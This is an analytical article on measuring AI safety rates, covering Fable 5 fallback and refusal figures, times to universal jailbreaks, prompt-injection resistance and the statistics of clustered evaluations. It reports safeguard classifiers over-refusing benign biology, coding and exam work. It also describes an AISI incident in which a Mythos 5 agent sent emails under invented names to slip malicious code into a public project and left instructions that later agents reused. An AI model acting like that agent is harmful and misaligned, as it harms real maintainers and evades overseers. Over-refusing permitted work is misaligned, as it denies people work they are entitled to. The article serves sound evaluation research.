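| Traffic per organisation in the group, relative to the average | Affected, if the group has all the affected traffic | Affected, if it has 80% |
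| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as average | 30% | 24% |
| 10 times | 3% | 2.4% |
| 100 times | 0.3% | 0.24% |

If one organisation accounts for 80% of the affected requests and traffic is equal, the other 999 share the remaining 6,000, or about six each. The safeguard could then affect every organisation at least once, so the estimate doesn't show that 99.9% of them would never encounter it. These figures are also based on a group of exactly 0.1% of organisations, although the estimate is "fewer than 0.1%". If the group were half that size and had average traffic, the safeguard could affect 60% of its requests.

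Users could count visible fallbacks but could not check an estimate of invisible ones. Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought the plan broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what someone asks or notifies them that it won't. Anthropic reversed the plan within about a day of the launch and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas the company can target an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives. By that reasoning, the visible version would flag more than 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic rewrote its description of this safeguard, according to its 11 June changelog, and the new description has no percentage. The change also means sessions with fallbacks now include a kind of request that wasn't in the launch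 figure.

### Refusals in Anthropic's earlier classifier papers

Anthropic had previously reported refusals as a share of "production traffic" in two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system.

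The 0.38 percentage points are the difference between the refusal rates with and without the classifiers, so they exclude blocked requests that the model would have declined anyway. The 0.05% is a rate for the new system and could include such requests. The improvement may therefore be larger than it appears from the two numbers.

Neither number is directly comparable with "less than 5% of sessions". If the 0.05% were a share of prompts and refusals were independent, about 0.5% of ten-prompt sessions would contain a refusal. That is a tenth of Fable's 5% upper bound, while the original 0.05% is a hundredth of it. Much of the remaining gap could come from scope, because Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions, while Fable's covered most of biology and chemistry, along with offensive security work.

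### Fallback rates by subject

Outside tests of Fable 5 around its launch found very different rates depending on the work:

| Test | Fallback or refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA, real-world work tasks | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten tests combined | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 9% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, long agent tasks | about 35% of tasks |

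Artificial Analysis (2026) says that most of the fallbacks in its index came from science questions. The index's 8% fallback rate is compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, although The Decoder contrasts the two. The 8% is a share of benchmark tasks, many of them about science, while Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions. On work tasks, Artificial Analysis found a rate below 5%.

A small unofficial test by seconds0 shows the differences between subjects more clearly. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and sent each question to Fable in a separate process so that no question could affect the next.

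| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, but that rate depends mostly on which subjects were chosen. It would have been 72% if the test had included only the four subjects with the most blocks. Fifteen questions per subject are enough to show that a biology student would have been blocked far more often than a philosophy student, but too few to show that high-school biology triggers the safeguards more often than virology does. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

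Tests that use single questions can also miss blocks that occur later in a task. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested the later model Fable 5.1 on data analysis. On most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Without a fallback, the user can lose the whole task.

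### How fallbacks change a benchmark score

When a safeguard blocks a test question, the evaluator can let Opus answer instead, count the question as a failure or leave it out. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for its main results because the API often refused questions about biology and cybersecurity (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

With that fallback, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 75.14% on the overall Vals Index. DeepLearning.AI reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the GPQA score to 55.56% and the Vals Index to 74.92%. Fable fell from second place to 94th on GPQA, but its overall index score barely changed.

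If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, they can also be used to estimate how many questions Fable refused. The scores differ by 37.62 points, so Opus must have correctly answered that share of the questions after Fable refused them. Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly, so it refused at most 44.44%. Its refusal rate on GPQA was therefore between 38% and 44%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer was at least 89%.

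Fable 5.1 came out in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks in which a fallback model (Opus 5 or Opus 4.8) helped.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with a fallback | 23 of 267 | 195 of 262 |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with those tasks counted as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, these percentages correspond to 60 successes with fallback and 28 without. Fable therefore completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. The same run scores 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on the scoring rule.

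The 23% score is closest to what a customer with fallback would get, and the 11% score is closest to what a customer without it would get. The 11% is a poor measure of Fable's ability, though, because some of the tasks counted as failures might have succeeded if Fable had been allowed to finish. The 42% measures Fable's own work, but only on tasks that didn't trigger the safeguards, and those tasks may be easier.

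The Agents' Last Exam results show that switching models can affect the pass rate more than which tasks are diverted. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable answered itself and 24.0% overall.

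The published figures for this test are slightly inconsistent. If the safeguards diverted 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%, but DeepLearning.AI gives 22.0%. A 22.0% pass rate would require the safeguards to have diverted about 15% of tasks. The 35% may include tasks that the safeguards flagged without handing them to Opus, or the scores may be weighted differently.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reports that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across its index. Its figure for Fable 5, about 8%, was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that fallbacks halved. If tasks with a fallback produced half as many tokens as the average task, and a fallback model wrote all of them, 8% of tasks would account for 4% of the tokens.

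### How the rate changed after launch

Anthropic suspended Fable on 12 June, three days after its public release. The US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

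Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a new session rate. The increase could matter because many people use Claude for code. If 40% of sessions involved coding and the new classifier triggered in an extra 2% of those, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, enough to take a launch rate of 4.5% above 5%.

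On 7 August, Anthropic announced a change in the other direction. It had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, then retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The introduction to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes this as cutting "blocked questions" by about 85%, which could suggest that 15% of biology questions are still blocked. Anthropic's figure is a reduction from an earlier number of fallbacks, which it didn't publish.

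The update's effect on the overall session rate depends on what share of fallbacks came from biology. Suppose 4% of sessions had a fallback before the update, each for a single reason. The rate would fall to 2.3% if biology caused half of them, but only to 3.7% if it caused a tenth.

The improvement also varied among biology users. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions and in biology education, but Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. If the update removed 850 of the everyday ones and none of the others, fallbacks would fall by 85% while researchers saw no improvement. Professional research would then account for 67%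 of the remaining fallbacks, up from 10%.

The session rate can also fall because affected users leave. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Suppose biologists account for 2% of Fable's sessions, and a fallback occurs in all of their sessions and in 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 3.96%. If the biologists all move to another model through the programme, Fable's rate falls to 2%, even though its classifiers have not changed.

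## How time enters a safety rate

A rate depends on the length of the time window it covers, even when the model, the classifiers and the users stay the same. The share of users affected in a year can be up to 52 times the share affected in a week.

### Risk, incidence rate and time to event

Epidemiologists distinguish three quantities:

- **Risk** is the share of a group who experience an event at least once during a stated period.
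- **Incidence rate** is the number of events divided by the total exposure, which is the amount of time or use in which an event could have happened. (Epidemiologists often count only each person's first event. The examples here include repeats.)
- **Time to event** is how long it takes until the first event.

Suppose a provider follows four users for ten weeks and records the weeks in which each one gets a refusal.

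| User | Weeks of use | Weeks with a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fay | 10 | 2, 3 and 7 |
| Gus | 10 | 9 |
| Hana | 10 | none |
| Ivo | 4, then cancels | none |

The incidence rate is 4 refusals in 34 user-weeks, or about 12 per 100 user-weeks. The time to the first refusal is two weeks for Fay, nine for Gus, more than ten for Hana and more than four for Ivo. The ten-week risk is 50% if the provider counts Ivo as unaffected and 67% if it leaves him out. Neither is quite right, because nobody knows whether Ivo would have had a refusal in the other six weeks. Statisticians call observations like his "censored".

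If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, each quantity can be calculated from the others:

risk over a period T = 1 − e^(−λT)

mean time to the first event = 1/λ

At 0.05 refusals per hour of use, the mean wait for a refusal is 20 hours. About 4.9% of users would have had one within an hour, and 63% within 20 hours.

Exposure can be measured in messages as well as hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives "incidence rates" per 100,000 conversation turns, and forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. ChatGPT users sent an average of 22.5 messages a week in October 2025, which is 1,170 a year. If violations were independent, a user who sent that many would have a 9.6% chance of at least one violation in a year. If violations clustered, a smaller share of users would be affected.

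### From a weekly share to a yearly one

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is a one-week risk. To see what it could mean over a year, suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week and the weekly share never changes.

| Who shows signs each week | Share of users in a year | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same people every week | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
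| 1% of users, each with a 15% chance every week | 1.0% | 8 million |
| People who each show signs in four weeks of the year, on average | 1.95% | 15.6 million |
| Anyone, with a 0.15% chance every week | 7.5% | 60 million |
| Different people every week | 7.8% | 62.4 million |

The 7.5% comes from treating each week as an independent draw: 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52. The general conversion, for a fixed group of users, is:

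yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ affected weeks per affected user

In reality, someone who is suicidal one week is much more likely than other users to be suicidal the next, so the yearly share should be well below 7.5%. OpenAI could narrow the range by also publishing a four-week share. A share close to 0.15% would mean that almost the same group of people showed signs each week, and a share close to 0.6% would mean that hardly anyone showed signs in more than one week.

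### Who counts as active

Someone who has a crisis in a week when they don't use ChatGPT isn't "active in a given week", so they are in neither the numerator nor the denominator of that week's rate.

A weekly figure also gives more weight to frequent users. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts that are active every week and 400,000 that are active one week in four. In a typical week, 200,000 accounts are active. Frequent users hold half of these but only a fifth of all accounts. If 300 frequent users and no occasional users show signs that week, the rate is 0.15% of active users but 0.06% of all accounts.

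Turnover also affects the yearly share. If the 800 million weekly users come from a pool of 1.6 billion people who are each active in half the weeks, and each active week is an independent draw, the yearly share is 3.8% instead of 7.5%. The number of people affected barely changes, at 61 million.

Growth has a similar effect. If a service grows steadily from 400 million to 800 million users over a year and nobody leaves, the yearly share is about 5.7%, assuming weeks are independent, because people who joined late had fewer weeks in which to be affected. The number of people affected each week doubles over the year, although the weekly share stays at 0.15%.

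A daily share can be smaller or larger than the weekly share. Suppose 150 of 100,000 weekly users show signs, a weekly share of 0.15%. If everyone uses the product daily and each affected person shows signs on only one day, the average daily share is 0.02%. If the 150 show signs every day and everyone else uses the product one day a week, an average of about 14,400 people are active each day and the daily share is 1.0%.

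### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Fable 5's bug bounty, with no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, has an observed incidence rate of zero, but the true rate could be higher. The "rule of three" gives an upper bound. It assumes that testers find jailbreaks independently at a constant rate of λ per hour:

1. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT).
2. Set that chance to 5%: e^(−λT) = 0.05.
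3. Take logarithms: λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.
4. The 95% upper bound is therefore λ = 3/T.

With T = 1,000, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one jailbreak per 333 hours. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no jailbreaks. Likewise, if none of n independent trials produces an event, the upper bound is about 3/n.

A much lower rate would also fit the result. At one jailbreak per 100,000 hours, testers would find no jailbreaks in 1,000 hours 99% of the time. The difference matters after release, when many more people can attack the model. If they spent 100,000 hours in total, they would find about 300 jailbreaks at the higher rate and one at the lower.

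The calculation also treats all hours as alike and independent, and there are several reasons to doubt this:

- **Skill.** If beginners with no chance of success put in 950 of the hours and experts put in 50, the bound is 3/50, or one jailbreak per 17 expert hours.
- **Learning.** Suppose any tester needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak. A hundred people who spend ten hours each will find none, while ten people who spend 100 hours each will all find one. Both groups put in 1,000 hours. Testers also bring experience from earlier work, and OpenAI says that many of its red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) build up knowledge and techniques over several launches.
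- **Person-hours and clock hours.** Twenty-five people can put in 1,000 person-hours in one working week. A thousand clock hours is about six weeks of round-the-clock testing, by any number of people. Anthropic says only "over 1,000 hours of testing" in its launch announcement.
- **Overlap.** Ten people who try the same published trick learn little more than one person would. Successes also come in batches. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

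Some of the most relevant testing has no stated length. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in what Anthropic calls "a brief initial testing window". This could mean an afternoon or a fortnight. Progress doesn't add to the count of completed jailbreaks, but it suggests that an hour of AISI's testing was more productive than an average hour in the bug bounty.

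The zero also covers only universal jailbreaks. The Amazon researchers' technique, which led to Fable's suspension, was narrower, according to AI Frontiers.

Developers also report computing time. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for OpenAI's next flagship, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The lower figure doesn't mean OpenAI tested Astra less, because it leaves out the attacking models, which had also become more efficient.

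Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, so the rule of three can't give an upper bound on jailbreaks found per hour.

### Hours until a safeguard breaks

AISI has broken the safeguards of many systems, so its results can be reported as a time to event.

| System | Area of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
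| Leading system, 2024–2025 | biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | biology | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | cybersecurity | "often developed within hours" |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the first two times, which measure expert effort. The Decoder reports the GPT-5.5 time. The phrase about GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI, which says AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch.

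The table doesn't show a trend across all four systems, because the areas of misuse differ. AISI reports that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, even for the same model. Companies also differ. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

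The roughly fortyfold gap between the first two systems is better evidence of improvement, because both tests covered biology. If both systems had the same constant hourly chance of being broken, a single attempt on each would produce a gap that large, in that direction, only about 2% of the time. But the expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability and had to develop a new attack for the second. Part of the gap therefore reflects what attackers had already published, and a system that takes seven hours to break today may take ten minutes once someone posts the method.

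AISI took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. At that rate, 1,000 hours of testing would produce about 167 jailbreaks. Fable's bug bounty produced none. Fable's safeguards may be much stronger, the bounty hunters may have been less effective than AISI's staff, or both. Having the same team attack both models with the same access would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and effort to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. By that standard, a safety report should compare the time it takes to develop a jailbreak with the time it takes to detect one. A seven-hour delay is useful if the provider notices the attack after two hours, but not if the provider takes two weeks, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak as soon as it works.

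For automated attacks, the number of attempts is often a better measure of exposure than hours. OpenAI tested models against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The average rate of resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%, and Astra's chance of resisting 1,000 in a row would be 12%.

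In a separate test with multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI plots how often the model resists every attempt against the number of attempts. A reader can use such a curve to find the result for an attacker who makes a given number of attempts, without assuming that the attempts are independent.

### 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs

A single agent run can last for hours and include several events, so the share of runs affected can be much lower than the number of events per run. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The number of affected Mythos 5 runs and the row for the other models are calculated by subtraction.

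| | Runs | Runs affected | Actions | Share of runs affected | Actions per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 15.6 |

The affected runs averaged 1.9 actions each, so dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs overstates the share of runs in which agents misbehaved, at 15.6%. The overall figures also mix very different models. The other five models together had no affected runs, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 7% of runs.

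The number of actions depends on what AISI treats as one action. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Willison describes a diagram showing emails sent under invented names to both of the project's maintainers, five file transfers and a fake message left for other agents. Each email and transfer could count as a separate action, or the whole campaign could count as one.

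The runs weren't independent either. AISI reports that one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and other materials, and that later agents found and used them. It also says that the 19 cases arose primarily from one agent's sustained line of activity. But each of the nine affected Mythos runs had at least one of the model's 17 actions, so no single run could have had more than nine, which is fewer than half of the 19. Either the activity continued across several runs, or AISI is using "primarily" loosely.

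This means the runs can't be treated as independent. If material left behind by one run led to misconduct in later ones, 8.2% could overstate how often an agent would misbehave in an environment without that material. The rate also applies to unusual conditions, since AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access.

Calculating actions per hour requires knowing how long the runs lasted. The timeline of the most serious case in Willison's post covers 34.5 hours. The rate would be one action per 222 hours if all 122 runs had lasted that long, but one per 15 hours if the other 121 had lasted two hours each.

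Run lengths also affect the comparison between models. AISI stopped all the evaluation runs within an hour of its security alert. A run stopped after two uneventful hours is censored, like Ivo's subscription, and shows little about what the agent would have done by hour 30.

Hours are an imperfect unit for agents because a faster model takes more actions in the same time. In another cybersecurity test, a simulated attack on a corporate network, AISI plots agents' progress against the tokens they used. The averages beyond 10 million tokens are based on fewer runs. A count of unsanctioned actions per million tokens would have the same limitation, since only long runs could show what agents do late in a task.

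### When the system changes during the window

Users had Fable 5 for about 11 of its first 30 days (9 June to 8 July), three in June before a suspension and eight in July after it. If Anthropic had published a daily fallback rate for this period by dividing the number of fallbacks by 30, it would have understated the daily rate during actual use by a factor of about 2.7.

The June and July versions also had different classifiers. If safeguards had triggered in 4% of sessions in June and 6% in July, and daily use had been equal, the combined rate would be 5.5%. Neither version had that rate, and only July's 6% would be a reasonable guide to the following week.

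"Early data" can become outdated for the same reason. In its framework for Fable's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk dual-use work only until it has better ways to ensure that only legitimate users have access. A session rate measured before such a change would no longer describe the product. Users may also change their behavior, testing a new model's limits in the first week and then settling into ordinary work.

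AISI may also have measured the time needed to break a version of GPT-5.5 that the public never used. After AISI found a jailbreak in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards, and The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. The updated version might have taken much more or less time to break.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the developer repeats only the attack it has just blocked. During testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak had a 10.0% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI added protections, the rate fell to 0%. This shows that the protections worked against that attack, but not that they would stop a different one. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

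Comparisons of live traffic can also mislead because people may ask different things in different weeks. OpenAI measured its 65% to 80% reductions in unsatisfactory replies against the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025, but didn't say in its October post whether the old and new versions answered messages from the same weeks. Suppose a model fails on 10% of difficult conversations and 1% of others. If difficult conversations fell from 20% of the total in August to 10% in October, the overall failure rate would fall by about a third, from 2.8% to 1.9%, with no change in the model.

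The 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm also can't be credited to the improved model alone, because OpenAI observed it while introducing both that model and additional safeguards.

OpenAI has since developed a way to compare models on the same traffic. For GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to label the replies. It then compared the results with a similar simulation of GPT-5.5. The forecast rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate of disallowed mental health replies fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both models answered messages from the same period, so a change in what users were asking can't explain either difference.

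The simulation can miss differences that build up over a conversation, since the new model writes only the last reply. If GPT-5.6 had answered the third message differently, the user might never have sent the tenth. Later traffic can also differ from the traffic in the simulation. OpenAI tried to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, but found it had changed the method too much for a fair comparison.

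## How much evidence stands behind a rate

The number of prompts behind a rate can greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 conversations, and the model refuses 200 of them (20%). If all the refusals come from ten conversations in which the model refused every prompt, the last 19 prompts in each conversation add no information beyond the first, so the evaluator has only 50 independent observations.

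### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as the prompts in one conversation, a cluster. They measure how alike the outcomes in a cluster are with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, define it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. It is 0 if outcomes in the same conversation are no more alike than outcomes in different ones, and 1 if they always match. With m prompts per cluster:

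design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of prompts ÷ design effect

For 1,000 prompts from 50 conversations:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes about two-thirds of the sample's value, because there are 20 prompts in each conversation.

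The formula assumes that all clusters are the same size and that any two prompts in a cluster are equally alike. Conversations often break the second assumption. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) explains that each reply depends on everything before it, and the user's next message depends on that reply, so neighbouring turns may be more alike than distant ones.

Single-turn tests can have clusters too. Evaluators often write prompts from a modest number of templates, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, and a model that fails on one version of a template will probably fail on others.

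### 120 prompts in 30 threads

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested whether one refusal in ChatGPT leads to others in the same conversation. On 14 November 2025, DeVilling opened 40 new conversations in the web interface, which was running GPT-5.1. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photo from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the text, then to make a clean recreation of the room. ChatGPT refused both requests.

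DeVilling then asked for four harmless images (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup) and a Python function. Ten control threads contained the same five requests without the photo. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests that followed the photo (96.67%) and none of the 40 in the control threads. It wrote the Python function in every thread.

DeVilling used Fisher's exact test to compare the two groups and calculated a confidence interval for each. Both methods treat prompts as independent, although the four image requests in a thread share a history. If ρ were 0.8, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the 120 prompts would provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. The interval for the refusal rate would widen from 91.7%–99.1% to about 85%–99%.

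However, the results don't suggest a ρ that high among the threads with the photo. ChatGPT generated four images there, each in a different thread. If ρ were 0.8, the four would probably have been bunched in one or two threads. The usual estimate of ρ from these counts is about −0.03, which makes the 120 prompts equivalent to roughly 120 independent ones. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four images.

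Combining the photo and control threads gives a ρ of about 0.88, because whether a thread began with the photo almost entirely determines what happens in it. The 160 prompts then provide as much evidence as about 44 independent prompts, close to the number of threads. A log of ordinary use would also mix conversations with and without an earlier refusal, so an evaluator can't measure ρ in one set of conversations and assume it holds in another.

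Clustering matters more for the control threads, which had no refusals in 40 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the upper limit on the refusal rate is 8.8%. If ChatGPT tends to block either every image in a thread or none, the threads provide only ten independent observations and the upper limit is 31%.

The main finding still holds if each thread is counted as one observation. Every thread with the photo had at least three refusals, and no control thread had any. If the photo made no difference, the chance of a split this complete would be about one in 850 million. DeVilling's finding that the effect didn't fade over ten minutes is less secure, because the refusals in the time breakdown add up to 117 instead of 116 and DeVilling didn't record times systematically in the first 20 threads.

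### Clustered standard errors

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of chance. For a pass rate p on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic, Miller recommends a version that allows for clusters:

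1. Calculate the ordinary standard error.
2. Subtract the overall average from each response's score.
3. For every pair of responses in the same cluster, multiply the two differences. The product is positive if both scores are above average or both are below it.
4. Add up the products, counting each pair twice, and divide by n².
5. Add the result to the square of the ordinary standard error, then take the square root.

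As a formula, with s_ic for the score of response i in cluster c and s̄ for the average:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

In the opening example, the ordinary standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the clustered one is 5.7. Using the clustered error widens the interval around the 20% refusal rate from 17.5%–22.5% to about 9%–31%. The evaluator doesn't have to guess ρ or make the clusters the same size to calculate the clustered error.

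Miller compared the two standard errors using Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each math question in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
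| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but provides much less evidence about a model's average score.

Clustered standard errors can still be too small when there are few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true rate. Intervals based on the normal distribution too often failed to contain that rate, with or without Miller's adjustment. Of the methods they tried on clustered data, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster was reliable at every sample size. A safety test with ten scenarios may need such a model, even if each scenario contains many prompts.

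*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and compares models on the same questions, so evaluators don't have to write these calculations themselves.

### When the number of prompts is random too

Suppose a provider samples users, records all their prompts and reports the share refused. Another sample of users would have different numbers of refusals and prompts, so chance affects both the numerator and the denominator. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) calls such a rate a ratio metric. Websites have the same problem when they assign users to different versions of a page but measure clicks per page view.

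The delta method approximates the combined effect of both sources of chance:

1. For each user, count the refusals and the prompts.
2. Divide total refusals by total prompts to get the overall rate.
3. Multiply each user's prompts by the overall rate to get the expected refusals, and subtract these from the user's actual refusals.
4. Take the standard deviation of those differences. Divide it by the average number of prompts per user and by the square root of the number of users.

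In the five-user log from earlier, the overall refusal rate is 10%. At that rate, Ada's 22 prompts would produce 2.2 refusals. She had 2, a difference of −0.2. Combining these differences across all five users gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If all four refusals had been Ada's, it would be 5.8 points. Treating the 40 prompts as independent gives 4.7 points in both cases. Five users are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the example shows how the distribution of refusals among users affects the standard error.

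Deng and colleagues tested the delta method in a simulation with 1,000 users, some much more active than others. The overall rate had a standard deviation of 0.90 percentage points across samples. The delta method estimated 0.91 points, while treating every observation as independent gave 0.52. A mixed-effects model, another common tool for clustered data, estimated the rate as 54.7% instead of 66.7% because it averaged users' rates rather than pooling their observations.

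The bootstrap over users needs no formula:

1. Draw users at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. Keep all the prompts of each user drawn.
2. Calculate the refusal rate.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling should draw users instead of individual prompts, because drawing prompts would break up each user's cluster and usually produce an interval that is too narrow.

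The delta method can fail badly when one user dominates. In the earlier Product B example, one heavy user sent 910 of the 1,000 prompts and received all 40 refusals. The delta method gives a narrow interval of about 3.2%–4.8%, because the heavy user sent most of the prompts and so has a refusal rate close to the overall rate. The bootstrap gives about 0%–4.3%, which extends to zero because 35% of the redrawn samples leave out the heavy user and therefore contain no refusals. Neither method can show how often a second heavy user would have been refused.

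### What 99.8% means on 1,000 and 10,000 prompts

A score of 99.8% means two failures in 1,000 prompts or 20 in 10,000. These are the 95% intervals if the prompts are independent:

| | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 2 | 20 |
| Normal approximation | 99.52% to 100.08% | 99.71% to 99.89% |
| Wilson interval | 99.27% to 99.95% | 99.69% to 99.87% |

The normal approximation gives an impossible upper limit with 1,000 prompts. It would also give an interval of zero width for a perfect score, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

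(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A score of 99.8% on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5 to 73 per 10,000. If a test of 10,000 prompts has a design effect of 10, it provides only as much evidence as 1,000 independent prompts, so with the same score its interval should be about as wide.

Suppose a new model scores 99.9% and the old one scored 99.8%. On 1,000 prompts, failures fall from two to one, which is no evidence of improvement. On 10,000 different prompts for each model, they fall from 20 to 10. If the models were equally safe, 30 failures would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. Detecting an improvement of this size 80% of the time would take about 23,500 independent prompts per model.

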